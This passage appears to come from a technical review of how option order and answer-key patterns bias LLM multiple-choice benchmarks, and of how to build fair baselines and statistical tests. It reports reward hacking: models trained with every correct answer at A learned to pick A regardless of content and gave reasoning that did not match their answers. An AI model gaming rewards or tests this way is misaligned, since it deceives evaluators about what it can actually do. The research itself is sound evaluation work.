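Wahi makes a related distinction between new inputs and new evaluators. New cases scored by the same flawed judge can reveal that a system memorised the old cases, but not that it exploits a flaw affecting all the judge's decisions. In multiple-choice testing, a pattern in the answer key can act like the flaw in the judge. Each entry in the key is correct, yet a model can gain points from the pattern without reading the options. Wahi adds that a protected set gradually loses its independence if its results keep influencing which version the designer selects, even when the designer sees only the total score.

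### Prompts that learned which answers are common

An automatic prompt optimiser is a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, using test results to decide what to change or keep. In several experiments, such programs learned which answers were frequent. The clearest examples come from older work on BERT, in which researchers asked the model to fill in the blank in sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". LAMA, the standard collection of these facts, covers 41 relations, and in some of them a single answer is correct more than half the time.

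*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which BERT had to name the place where a person had worked. The handwritten prompt "x used to work in y" was right 11% of the time. The prompt "x was born in y", which an automatic method had mined from text, was right 40% of the time, even though it expresses a different relation. When Cao and colleagues hid the person's name, BERT's predictions from the second prompt matched the overall spread of answers in LAMA much more closely than its predictions from the first.

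They also built a second collection, WIKI-UNI, in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, used both collections to compare handwritten prompts with optimised prompts from AutoPrompt, which searches for a sequence of words, and OptiPrompt, which searches for vectors that need not correspond to any words.

| Prompts for BERT-base | Accuracy with uneven answers (LAMA) | Accuracy with even answers (WIKI-UNI) |
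|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 37.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9% | 20.6% |
| OptiPrompt | 49.4% | 23.1% |

AutoPrompt's advantage over the handwritten prompts shrank from 6.8 points on LAMA to 0.6 on WIKI-UNI, and OptiPrompt's from 12.3 to 3.1. WIKI-UNI contains different facts and is harder for every prompt, which could explain part of the change. But Xu and colleagues also measured the accuracy of ignoring each question's subject and always giving the answer that the prompt alone makes most likely. For OptiPrompt, this scored 16.5% on LAMA and 1.7% on WIKI-UNI.

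Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, had already tested for this with OptiPrompt, the method they invented. They optimised prompts for a copy of BERT whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The copy contained no facts, yet OptiPrompt still got some correct answers out of it, so those answers must have come from the data used to tune the prompt. They also found that AutoPrompt's prompt for the offices people had held made BERT with its normal weights answer "bishop" every time.

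Their next test suggests that part of the improvement was real. They divided the facts into those that simple models could predict from the tuning data alone and those they could not. Compared with handwritten prompts, OptiPrompt raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the predictable facts and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the others. Zhong and colleagues warn that some facts in the second group may still be predictable in ways their simple models missed, so part of the 8.7-point gain may also come from learning the tuning data. An optimised prompt can evidently both bring out knowledge and exploit answer frequencies.

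In a more recent case, described in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite Claude 3.7 Sonnet's prompts for Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. The right answer for a character is occasionally "unknown", but Claude was usually wrong when it gave that answer. One of the best prompts had a section with the false claim that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers" and an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely. When the researchers tested the prompt's eight sections separately and removed them one at a time, this section made a clear difference to accuracy.

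They traced the instruction to another model acting as a critic, which had wrongly claimed that a puzzle had a definite answer. When the optimiser received the true answers instead, it usually wrote softer and more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". With this advice, Claude often still gave up early and scored lower. The false instruction could have helped by steering Claude towards the more frequent answers or by making it work longer on each puzzle. A test with many more "unknown" answers would help to separate these explanations, because the first effect would then lower the score.

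Prompt optimisers don't usually depend on learning the answers. In most of their experiments, Melcer and colleagues found no significant loss when they tuned prompts on deliberately wrong answers. They think the gains usually come from general instructions about format and step-by-step work. Estimates of how often optimisers write exploitative instructions depend on what counts as exploitation. In *PrefPO* (2026), a language model checked prompts for attempts to game the scoring criteria. It flagged 86% of the prompts from the optimiser TextGrad and 37% of those from PrefPO's own method, but it also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, including one that merely asked for a response in English.

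All these cases involve frequent answers, but an optimiser can exploit frequent positions in the same way. If C is correct more often than the other options, it can easily add the instruction "if unsure, choose C" to the prompt. Training with rewards can build a similar habit into a model's weights if the correct answer is always in the same position.

### Does exploiting a preference count as improvement?

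A common objection to gains from reordering runs as follows:

1. The new prompt did not change the model's weights.
2. The cue it added, the position of the options, is irrelevant to their content.
3. Therefore, the model's understanding did not improve.

The first premise is true, and it shows that the model learned nothing lasting from the new prompt. But it is equally true of every other prompt. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason before answering also left its weights unchanged, yet the model then got more MMLU questions right and flipped on fewer of them. The reasoning prompt revealed that the model could already answer more of the questions than its direct answers suggested.

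In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested three optimisers on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, but the answers broke other requirements much more often, which at first looked like exploitation. The main cause was a limit of 200 tokens per response. The new prompts made the model reason before answering, and it often reached the limit before giving an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, no answers were missing and accuracy rose further.

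The benefit of such instructions depends on the task. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed thousands of edits that optimisers had made. On tasks that involve following a sequence of steps, edits that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning did about 6 points better than other edits. This association was one of only two among 60 that survived a correction for multiple tests, but it is observational and doesn't prove that those edits caused the gains. They also found that improvements on one benchmark often failed to carry over to another.

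"Understanding" in the conclusion could mean what the model's weights make possible, or it could mean how far a question's content determines the model's answer, the sense introduced at the start. In the first sense, no prompt can improve understanding, so the argument applies to any prompt change and not specifically to reordering options. In the second sense, a prompt can improve it, so the first premise no longer supports the conclusion.

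The second premise is weaker than it looks. An option's position carries no information about the answer if the order is random, but it does if a ranker chose the order. Even an order that carries no information can help the model choose based on content. Suppose a model strongly favours position A and treats B and C equally. If its two leading options are at A and B, its preference for A may determine the answer. If they are at B and C, it chooses the one it rates better on content. Moving the options changes neither the model's weights nor what the options mean, but the answer now depends more on content. A designer could arrange this without the answer key by first checking which two options the model considers most likely.

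Wenliang and colleagues give a cleaner example of exploiting a bias to improve performance on the intended task. They studied predictors of coin flips. In one setup, half the training sequences came from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and half from one that does so 70% of the time. Suppose a user wants the predictor to forecast the second coin and can first give it ten flips as a prompt. For an ideal predictor, seven heads and three tails, a typical result for that coin, would make it about 340 times as likely as the other. Ten heads would make it about 276,000 times as likely, although neither coin often produces such a run. The best prompt is therefore atypical of the task, and it works because of the predictor's training data.

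Wenliang and colleagues write that the best prompts "overcome and exploit the biases built into the predictor at pretraining". In the coin example, such a prompt improves forecasts on every new sequence from the 70% coin because it identifies the right task. An option order tuned to an uneven answer key also exploits a bias, but it only makes the model choose the key's common positions more often. Calling a gain "exploitation" therefore does not settle whether it is an improvement.

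The objection also depends on the premise that the gain would disappear if position carried no information about the correct answer. This was true of LLaMA-30B, which gained accuracy when every correct answer was at A but lost accuracy when every one was at D. It is false of a prompt that makes a model reason its way to more correct answers regardless of their position. Whether it is true of a particular prompt has to be tested, because it doesn't follow from the first two premises.

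### The engineer's question and the measurer's

A prompt can be a good choice for an engineer who wants to know whether a system works where people will use it, but a poor one for someone who wants to know what the model can do.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, make a similar distinction between application-centric and model-centric evaluation. They argue that a company choosing a model should first optimise a prompt for each candidate, because it will do so before deployment anyway. They tested five models on eight datasets, three public and five from the software company SAP. They ranked the models using the same default prompt, then again using a prompt optimised for each model.

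The two rankings had little in common. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.23 when the researchers optimised only the instructions, and 0.36 on the public datasets when they optimised worked examples as well. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place under both methods, so a company that relied on the default prompt would have chosen a different model.

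Some of this reshuffling may be noise. Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the optimisation to see how much its results vary, and small changes can reverse the ranks of models with similar scores. On OpenbookQA, a science test on which the models already did well, optimisation brought little benefit, yet the rankings before and after were almost unrelated. Even so, a single fixed prompt can understate one model's ability more than another's, so it isn't a neutral measure either.

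For an engineer, a gain from position preference is legitimate if its cause will also be present when the system is in use. A bank that sorts its list of intents by similarity to each customer's message can sort the list the same way for new messages. An order that suits a public benchmark's answer key is useless to the bank, because its customers' requests do not follow that key. However, a company whose product answers questions from one exam publisher could benefit from that publisher's habits in placing correct answers, but the publisher could change them without notice.

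The measurer needs a prompt that lets the model perform well, which may mean improving on the default, but that doesn't raise its score by matching where a particular answer key tends to put the correct answers. For the tuned Llama-3-8B that Raimondi and Gabbrielli tested, the engineer's figure is the 49% accuracy with the sorted list, while the measurer would want the mean accuracy with the correct label in each of the 150 positions. The 49% is correct as the accuracy of the whole sorting system, but it shouldn't be reported as Llama-3-8B's own ability to classify messages because it includes the ranker's contribution.

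## Shuffled baselines and balanced orders

The simplest baseline for a reordering method is the model's accuracy with the options in the benchmark's published order. But as with the fixed list of intents in the sorting study, that order may happen to suit the model badly, making almost any other order look like an improvement. A fairer baseline is the model's accuracy when the order carries no information about the answer.

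### What the early shuffling studies measured

In *When Benchmarks Are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to a test, such as reordering the options or changing how the model's answer is read, moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) tested ten open-weight models on all of MMLU, with the options in their original order and in two random shuffles. They reported that every model lost accuracy, with the best falling from 80.3% to 75.3% and the weakest from 51.7% to 38.0%.

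These losses don't show that the printed order favours the models. The second figure counts a question only if the model was right in both the printed and the shuffled order, so it can never be higher than the first. A model that got just as many questions right after shuffling, but not all the same ones, would also show a loss.

We can estimate the loss to expect if the printed order has no advantage. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random among four options, independently in each order. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, and the share it gets right in both orders is k + (1 − k)/16. If its accuracy is p percent, it gets 1.25p − 25 percent right in both orders. The table compares this estimate with some reported results, all for instruction-tuned models.

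| Model and questions | Right in printed order | Right in both orders | Expected from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, all of MMLU | 80.3% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, all of MMLU | 66.4% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, all of MMLU | 70.6% | 60.7% | 63.3% |
| Falcon-40B, all of MMLU | 54.7% | 39.8% | 43.4% |
| Gemma-7B, all of MMLU | 51.7% | 38.0% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3-70B, problem-solving subjects | 72.1% | 64.5% | 65.1% |
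| Gemma-7B, problem-solving subjects | 38.9% | 22.2% | 23.6% |

Guessing accounts for almost all of the loss in the Llama-3 models and most of it in the others. It also accounts for most of the larger losses in problem-solving subjects, where the models were less accurate to begin with.

A position or letter preference would make the loss larger, again without any advantage for the printed order. The extreme case is a model that always answers with the same letter, since a random shuffle leaves the correct option at that letter only a quarter of the time. On MMLU's moral scenarios, Mistral-7B fell from 31.4% to 7.1%, close to the 7.9% that such a model would score. The study is therefore good evidence that these models' answers were unstable. Comparing plain accuracy in the two orders would show whether the printed order helps, because plain accuracy can rise as well as fall.

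### Memorised order, logical order and "all of the above"

A printed order can still give a model a real advantage, possibly because the model saw the test in training and memorized the options in that order. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, tested whether such memorization can be detected. They chose 600 questions that a model had answered wrongly and trained it on 300 of them. They then computed the probability the model assigned to each question with its options in every possible order. If the printed order was the most probable, they flagged the question as one the model had seen.

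On MMLU, this test had an F1 score between 79% and 85% for the four models trained in the study. F1 combines the share of seen questions that the test flags with the share of flagged questions that had been seen. A score of 83% could mean that the test flags 74% of the seen questions and 4% of the others, or that it flags all of the seen questions and 41% of the others. So training on a benchmark can make its printed order detectable, but this result doesn't measure how much accuracy the model would lose if the options were reordered.

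Related tests use the order of the questions in a dataset instead of the options in a question, and they can miss contamination or falsely indicate it. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) applied one to models that the researchers had deliberately trained on test data, and the test missed most of them. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026), a model assigned the released order of PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, a higher probability than random orders. BLIP-2, a non-medical model included for comparison, did too. The paper attributed this to the dataset's structure, which groups questions by source slide, rather than to memory in the model under test.

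Gupta and colleagues report that more than 95% of MMLU questions list their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, which may make the questions easier to follow. An evaluator can separate the effect of logical order from memory of the printed order by reversing lists of numbers, because 3, 2, 1, 0 is still logical but isn't the printed order. An evaluator can also shuffle the options in questions written after the model's training ended, since the model can't have memorised them.

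Some options only make sense in one position. "All of the above" means nothing at the top of a list, and "both A and B" changes its meaning when other options move to A and B. Relational options like these were the correct answers to 41 of Hanna and Feng's MMLU questions, and 37 of them were in position D.

This can look like position bias even where none is possible. When Hanna and Feng showed GPT-4.1 mini one option at a time, without letters or positions, it was right on 77.4% of the questions whose correct answer was printed at D, and on 83.5% to 86.6% of those at A, B or C. Leaving out the questions with a relational correct answer raised the figure for D to 82.6%. Much of the gap therefore came from which questions had their answer at D. An evaluator should report questions with relational options separately from the main comparison, or reword the options (for example, "all of the other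 options") so that they make sense in any position.

### How many orders to run

More orders make a better baseline but cost more model calls.

| Baseline | Calls, 4 options | Calls, 10 options | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random shuffle | 1 | 1 | Any systematic link between the printed order and the answer | The luck of that shuffle |
| Several random shuffles | 1 per shuffle | 1 per shuffle | The same link and much of the luck | Small chance imbalances in where the correct answers fall |
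| All rotations | 4 | 10 | Any imbalance in where the correct answers fall | Effects of which options stand next to each other |
| All permutations | 24 | 3,628,800 | Every effect of order on average accuracy | Random variation between identical calls |

In the earlier test with 200 questions and a 30% flip rate, random shuffling gave the accuracy from a single shuffle a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Averaging four independent shuffles halves this to about 1 point, and averaging 24 reduces it to 0.4. The evaluator has to report the average, because picking the best shuffle would make chance variation look like a gain.

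Rotations usually give the most benefit per call, but rotating the printed list keeps most of its sequence. The list 10, 20, 30, 40 becomes 20, 30, 40, 10, which a model could still recognise or process more easily. Starting the rotations from a separate random order for each question solves this without adding calls. Answers to individual questions will still depend somewhat on order, as they did when Khan and colleagues averaged over four rotations. Adding the rotations of the reversed list brings the total to eight calls per question, a third of the 24 needed for all permutations.

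The evaluator should also repeat the test with the options in the same order, especially if the model reasons before answering. Hanna and Feng sent the same 100 MMLU questions to each model four times at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimise randomness. The table shows how many questions got the same answer every time.

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 96 |
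| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 73 |

Random variation can explain little of these models' flip rates when they answer directly, but it explains more when they use reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B flipped on 53.3% of MMLU questions over four rotations of the options, but in this smaller sample it changed its answer on 27% of questions over four identical prompts.

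### Conditions for testing a sorting method

Suppose someone wants to know whether sorting options by similarity to the question works, and why. The test needs eight conditions:

- the printed order
- a random order, averaged over all rotations from a random start
- the real sort
- the reversed sort
- a sort that uses similarity scores taken from other questions
- the ranker's top choice alone, without the language model
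- the order-aggregated answer
- the order-aggregated answer with the ranker's score added

Each of the following differences in accuracy isolates one possible source of a gain.

| Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Random order minus printed order | How unlucky the printed order was |
| Real sort minus random order | The whole effect of sorting |
| Real sort minus sort with other questions' scores | The ranker's information about this question |
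| Sort with other questions' scores minus random order | Effects of sorting that don't depend on the question, such as moving short options up |
| Real sort minus reversed sort | The effect of putting the ranker's favourites first instead of last |
| Real sort minus ranker alone | What the language model adds to the ranker |
| Order-aggregated answer minus random order | The gain from combining several orders |
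| Aggregated answer with the ranker's score minus without it | The ranker's information when it doesn't depend on position |

To build a shuffled baseline for the ranker, the evaluator scores each question's options against the text of another question, drawn at random, and sorts the options by those scores. A ranker that tends to favour short options will still do so, and the order will still vary between questions, but the order no longer depends on which option matches the question.

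In intent classification, all messages share the same labels, so the evaluator can order one message's options using another message's ranking. The other message must be drawn from a pool that includes messages with the same intent. If its intent were always different, its ranking would tend to place the correct label lower in the list, which would make the real sort look better by comparison.

Reversing a sorted list leaves every option next to the same neighbours. If sorting helps because it puts similar options side by side, the reversed list should help too. If it helps because the model tends to pick options near the top, the reversed list should give lower accuracy than a random order. Relational options such as "All of the above" would distort this comparison. That phrase shares few words with most questions, so a similarity ranker will often put it near the bottom, where it makes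 sense, and reversing the list will move it near the top.

The evaluator should also split the results by where the ranker placed the correct option, because sorting can lower accuracy on questions where the ranker placed it low. This split requires the answer key, but only after the model has answered.

The whole test takes 11 calls for a four-option question. The printed order, the real sort and the reversed sort take one call each. Random order takes four, and sorting by scores drawn from other questions takes another four, one per draw. The aggregated answers reuse the random-order calls.

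### Two readings of the same gain

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two companies each test a sorting method on 1,000 four-option questions, and both see accuracy rise from 61% with the options in printed order to 66% with them sorted. One company has a weak ranker and the other a useful one. The table gives the number of correct answers. "High" means the ranker put the correct option in the top two places, and "low" means the bottom two.

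| Condition | Weak ranker: all 1,000 | High (510) | Low (490) | Useful ranker: all 1,000 | High (600) | Low (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed order | 610 | 316 | 294 | 610 | 384 | 226 |
| Random order | 655 | 339 | 316 | 620 | 390 | 230 |
| Real sort | 660 | 390 | 270 | 660 | 450 | 210 |
| Reversed sort | 650 | 288 | 362 | 580 | 330 | 250 |
| Other questions' scores | 656 | 341 | 315 | 621 | 392 | 229 |
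| Ranker alone | 280 | 280 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Order-aggregated | 680 | 352 | 328 | 650 | 410 | 240 |
| Order-aggregated with ranker | 681 | 356 | 325 | 690 | 470 | 220 |

For the company with the weak ranker, 4.5 of the 5 points came from replacing an unfavorable printed order. Random order scored 65.5%, and sorting by the ranker's scores did only 0.4 points better than sorting by scores taken from other questions. Position did affect the model's answers, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Compared with random order, sorting gained 51 correct answers where the ranker had placed the correct option high and lost 46 where it had placed it low. The company could drop the ranker and shuffle the options for nearly the same accuracy, or combine four orders and reach 68%.

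The other company's printed order scored only 1 point below random order. Sorting its options by the ranker's scores for each question beat random order by 4 points and beat sorting by other questions' scores by 3.9, while reversing the sort scored 4 points below random order. This pattern would be expected if the ranker tends to put correct answers in the positions the model prefers. The gain should carry over to new questions of the same kind, but 66% is the accuracy of the ranker and the model together, compared with 62% for the model alone in random order.

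Sorting also lost this company 20 correct answers on questions where the ranker placed the correct option low. If those questions came from customers with unusual wording, the company might not want the trade. Adding the ranker's score to the aggregated answer did better overall, at 69%, but it took four calls instead of one. It also lost 20 correct answers on questions where the ranker placed the correct option low, compared with aggregating without the ranker.

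### Testing whether a difference is real

Both companies used the same questions in every condition, so they can compare results question by question. McNemar's test does this for two conditions at a time. It sets aside the questions with the same result in both conditions and tests whether the rest split evenly between gains and losses.

Suppose the useful ranker's sort corrected 95 answers and spoiled 56, compared with a sort using one draw of other questions' scores. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time (p = 0.002), so chance is a poor explanation. Suppose the weak ranker's sort corrected 128 answers and spoiled 124. Under the same assumption, a split at least that uneven would occur about 85% of the time (p = 0.85).

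The weak ranker's result is not statistically significant, but this does not prove that the two orders are equally good. The estimated difference is 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.7 (the sort is worse) to 3.5 (the sort is better).

To show that a difference is negligible, the company needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, it decides how large a difference would matter, for example 2 points in either direction. It then tests separately whether it can rule out a loss of 2 points or more and a gain of 2 points or more. At the usual 5% level, both tests pass if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2. For the weak ranker, that interval runs from about −2.2 to 3.0, so the equivalence test fails. With 4,000 questions and the same rates of gain and loss, the interval would run from −0.9 to 1.7 and the equivalence test would pass.

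Real results can also show no significant difference without establishing equivalence. In Ku's LSAT study, one small model lost 130 correct answers and gained 129 when the options were shuffled (p = 1.00), but the result still failed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin.

McNemar's test needs one result per question in each condition, so an average over several orders needs another method, such as a question-level bootstrap. The company draws 1,000 questions at random from its 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference in accuracy. It does this perhaps 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the useful ranker's 3.9-point advantage over the sort with other questions' scores, the interval would be about 1.5 to 6.3 points.

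When the company draws a question for the bootstrap, it must keep all of that question's answers together. Four rotations of 1,000 questions produce 4,000 answers, but these aren't independent, because a question that is easy in one rotation is likely to be easy in the others. Treating them as independent could shrink the interval to as little as half its correct width. The bootstrap accounts only for the choice of questions. To find out how much the result depends on which scores the control borrowed, the company has to repeat the draw of those scores.

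Testing many methods makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. Hanna and Feng made 36 comparisons with direct answering on MMLU, nine for each model. For Llama-3.1-8B, taking a majority vote over rotations of the options corrected 98 wrong answers and made 66 right answers wrong, which gives p = 0.015 before correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's correction, which is stricter when there are more comparisons, raised p to 0.289. The bootstrap interval for the same gain was 0.6 to 5.0 points, which excludes zero but is not adjusted for the other 35 comparisons. The vote may well help this model, but reporting only this comparison out of 36 would overstate the evidence.

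### Unchanged accuracy can hide changed answers

Passing an equivalence test shows only that total accuracy is similar. In the weak-ranker example, the two sorts differed by 4 correct answers out of 1,000, but 252 questions changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, found this on a larger scale. They tested nine models that return probabilities for a given list of options without writing any text. Six of the datasets used ordinal scales, whose options are grades of one quality, such as levels of politeness, and three others used unordered categories. Each dataset had 5,000 items, and they showed the models every item with its options in the original order and in two different random orders.

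A model's answers in the two random orders agreed on only 58% to 78% of items on the ordinal scales, depending on the model, but on at least 95.6% of items on the unordered categories. Yet randomising the order never changed a model's average accuracy by more than 0.95 points on either kind of task. Some answers became right while others became wrong, and switching from one wrong grade to another did not affect accuracy. Such switches were probably common, because the models were right on fewer than 30% of the ordinal items.

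Randomising the option order on the ordinal scales lowered accuracy for four models, by about half a point at most, and raised it for five. The original order probably followed the scale, and if so, these results also help test whether a logical order improves accuracy.

The grades the models gave did change. KEV-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, was right on 24.6% of ordinal items in the original order and 24.9% in random order. In the original order, 45.7% of its answers would have had to move to another grade to match the true distribution, compared with 29.3% in random order. The two orders could therefore produce quite different estimates of how many reviews were positive, even though the model's accuracy was almost the same.

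## Testing on answer positions the prompt was not tuned on

Suppose a designer keeps a prompt because it scored best on a test where A was correct more often than any other letter. New questions from the same source will probably share that pattern, so the designer has to move the correct answers to other positions and measure accuracy again with the prompt unchanged. The new spread of correct answers is a held-out answer-position distribution.

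How the correct answers are spread across positions can change a model's score. The model in the 100-question example scores 77% when every correct answer is at A, 65% when they are all at B, 62% at C and 56% at D. If the positions of the correct answers are unrelated to question difficulty, its expected score on a mixed key is the average of these four figures, weighted by the share of correct answers at each letter. A key with 40% of the answers at A, 30% at B, 20% at C and 10% at D gives an expected score of 68.3%. The reversed key, with 10% at A and 40% at D, gives 61.7%, and an even key gives 65%.

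### Changing the key and keeping the prompt

Suppose the designer tries two new prompts on the 40/30/20/10 key. One tells the model to choose A when unsure, and the other asks it to reason before answering. The figures for both are invented.

| Prompt | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Tuning key | Even key | Reversed key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 65% | 62% | 56% | 68.3% | 65% | 61.7% |
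| Choose A when unsure | 90% | 62% | 58% | 50% | 71.2% | 65% | 58.8% |
| Reason first | 80% | 70% | 68% | 66% | 73.2% | 71% | 68.8% |

On the tuning key, both new prompts score higher than the original, by 2.9 and 4.9 points. On the even key, the gain from choosing A disappears, while the gain from reasoning grows to 6 points. On the reversed key, the first prompt scores 2.9 points lower than the original and the second scores 7.1 points higher. A designer who has run all four single-letter tests can calculate the expected score on any other key without calling the model again.

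A cautious designer could also compare prompts by their accuracy at their worst letter, which here is 56%, 50% and 66%. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) proposes a more general method that automatically searches for the prompt with the best worst-case score over a range of test distributions. The evidence that it helps is weak, because the paper reports different gains for what appears to be the same rewriting task. The abstract gives a rise from 61% to between 85% and 90%, while the results section gives a rise from 63% to 68%.

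To move the correct answer to a target position, *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* swapped it with the option already there and left the other two in place. Accuracy in its ordinary single run, where correct answers were spread roughly evenly across positions, was very close to the average of the four runs with moved answers. A single run with such an even spread can therefore be a good estimate of order-averaged accuracy. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) describes a stricter shuffle in which no correct answer may stay in its original position, so memorising the original answer letters does not help a model.

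If a method sorts the options by content, moving the answers beforehand has no effect. The equivalent test uses questions for which the ranker places the correct option near the top less often, such as customer messages that share few words with the bank's labels.

### A model trained with every answer at A

The clearest demonstration of the problem comes from training rather than prompting. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained models on 1,266 of them by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. Models earned rewards for choosing the correct letter and for using the right format, but not for the reasoning they wrote beforehand. One version of the training data spread the correct answers over the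 four letters, while the other always placed the correct answer at A.

Every reward in the second version was correct, but a model could earn it by solving the problem or by always choosing A. To find out which the models had learned, Mishra and colleagues tested them on 135 new problems with the answers in random positions. After the always-A training, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 99% of problems and got 26% right. After training on the spread-out answers, it had chosen A on 33% and got 67% right. Both always-A models would probably have scored very well on a test where every correct answer was A.

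Some of these models could still do the mathematics. One problem asked for the difference in price between a $9 juice box and an $11 one. Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out $2, which was option D, but answered A. The researchers counted such cases in two ways. A program checked whether the reasoning ended in the correct number but the chosen option was wrong, and a language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution.

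| Model | Spread-out training, number check | Spread-out training, judge | Always-A training, number check | Always-A training, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 11.4% | 28.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 5.7% | 19.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 29.1% |

The two checks give very different rates for Qwen2.5-3B, so the true rate is uncertain, but both rates rose sharply. The larger Qwen models mostly did not use the shortcut and kept their accuracy. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Llama 3.1-8B is larger than Qwen2.5-7B and was much more affected.

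The habit also carried over to other questions. On 50 MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after the always-A training, compared with 27% after the other training. Mishra and colleagues also asked the always-A model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The model chose by position rather than content, picking killing in 84% of 50 samples when that option was at A and in none when it was at B.

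The researchers then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with the correct answers spread across the letters. Some models recovered almost completely, but others recovered only partly. Two of the three trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions. A test on mathematics alone could miss some of the remaining bias.

These test sets are small. With 135 problems, the margin of error on a score of 31% is about 8 points either way, and the MMLU figures are even less precise. The career question is a single prompt. But Llama's 51-point fall is far too large for sampling error to explain. Real answer keys also rarely put every answer at one letter, as this setup does, and less extreme patterns may have much weaker effects.

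### Patterns in worked examples

Worked examples in a prompt can produce a similar bias without any training. Mishra and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and others reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always A. The models then generated reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern, and accuracy fell by up to 36%.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, looked for this effect using NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words. Each question has four options, also made of random words, and the researchers picked one at random as correct. Knowledge can't help answer these questions, so a model with no other clue should score 25%. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models with five worked examples in the prompt. In one run, the correct answers to the examples and the test questions were all at A, in another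 they were all at B, and so on.

The table shows average accuracy over these runs for five of the models. For the last column, Nowak and colleagues replaced the option letters with identical dashes and asked the model to write out the text of its chosen option. A program then matched that text to the list of options.

| Model | Letters | Dashes and full text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.4% | 54.0% |
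| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 26.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 40.3% | 30.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning openly referred to the answers in the examples. Qwen3-8B still scored far above chance without openly referring to them in its reasoning. Writing out the option's text reduced the scores more than replacing the letters did. GPT-OSS-20B scored 54% even with both changes, probably because the positions in the list still followed the pattern.

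The comparison with the original random key is unclear. Nowak and colleagues write that every model scored around 25% on it, which would show that the pattern caused the high scores, but their results table lists 96.3% for GPT-OSS-20B under "original". The table's averages are correct only if they cover four runs instead of the expected five, so the "original" column is probably a mislabeled run with moved answers.

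The study also shows that if an evaluator moves the answers in the worked examples along with those in a held-out test, the model can learn from the examples where the answers are. Nowak and colleagues ran CommonsenseQA, a five-option test, with and without moving the answers in the examples. Each figure below is the average of six runs, one in the original order and one for each of the five letters, with every correct test answer placed at that letter.

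| Model | Answers in examples moved too | Examples left alone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 44.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 84.8% | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.7% | 73.7% |
| Average of all 13 models | 79.3% | 73.9% |

All 13 models scored higher when the correct answers in the examples followed the same position pattern as those in the test questions. An evaluator who moved the answers in both would have overestimated the models and might have taken the high scores as a sign of robustness. The examples therefore have to stay the same while the test answers move.

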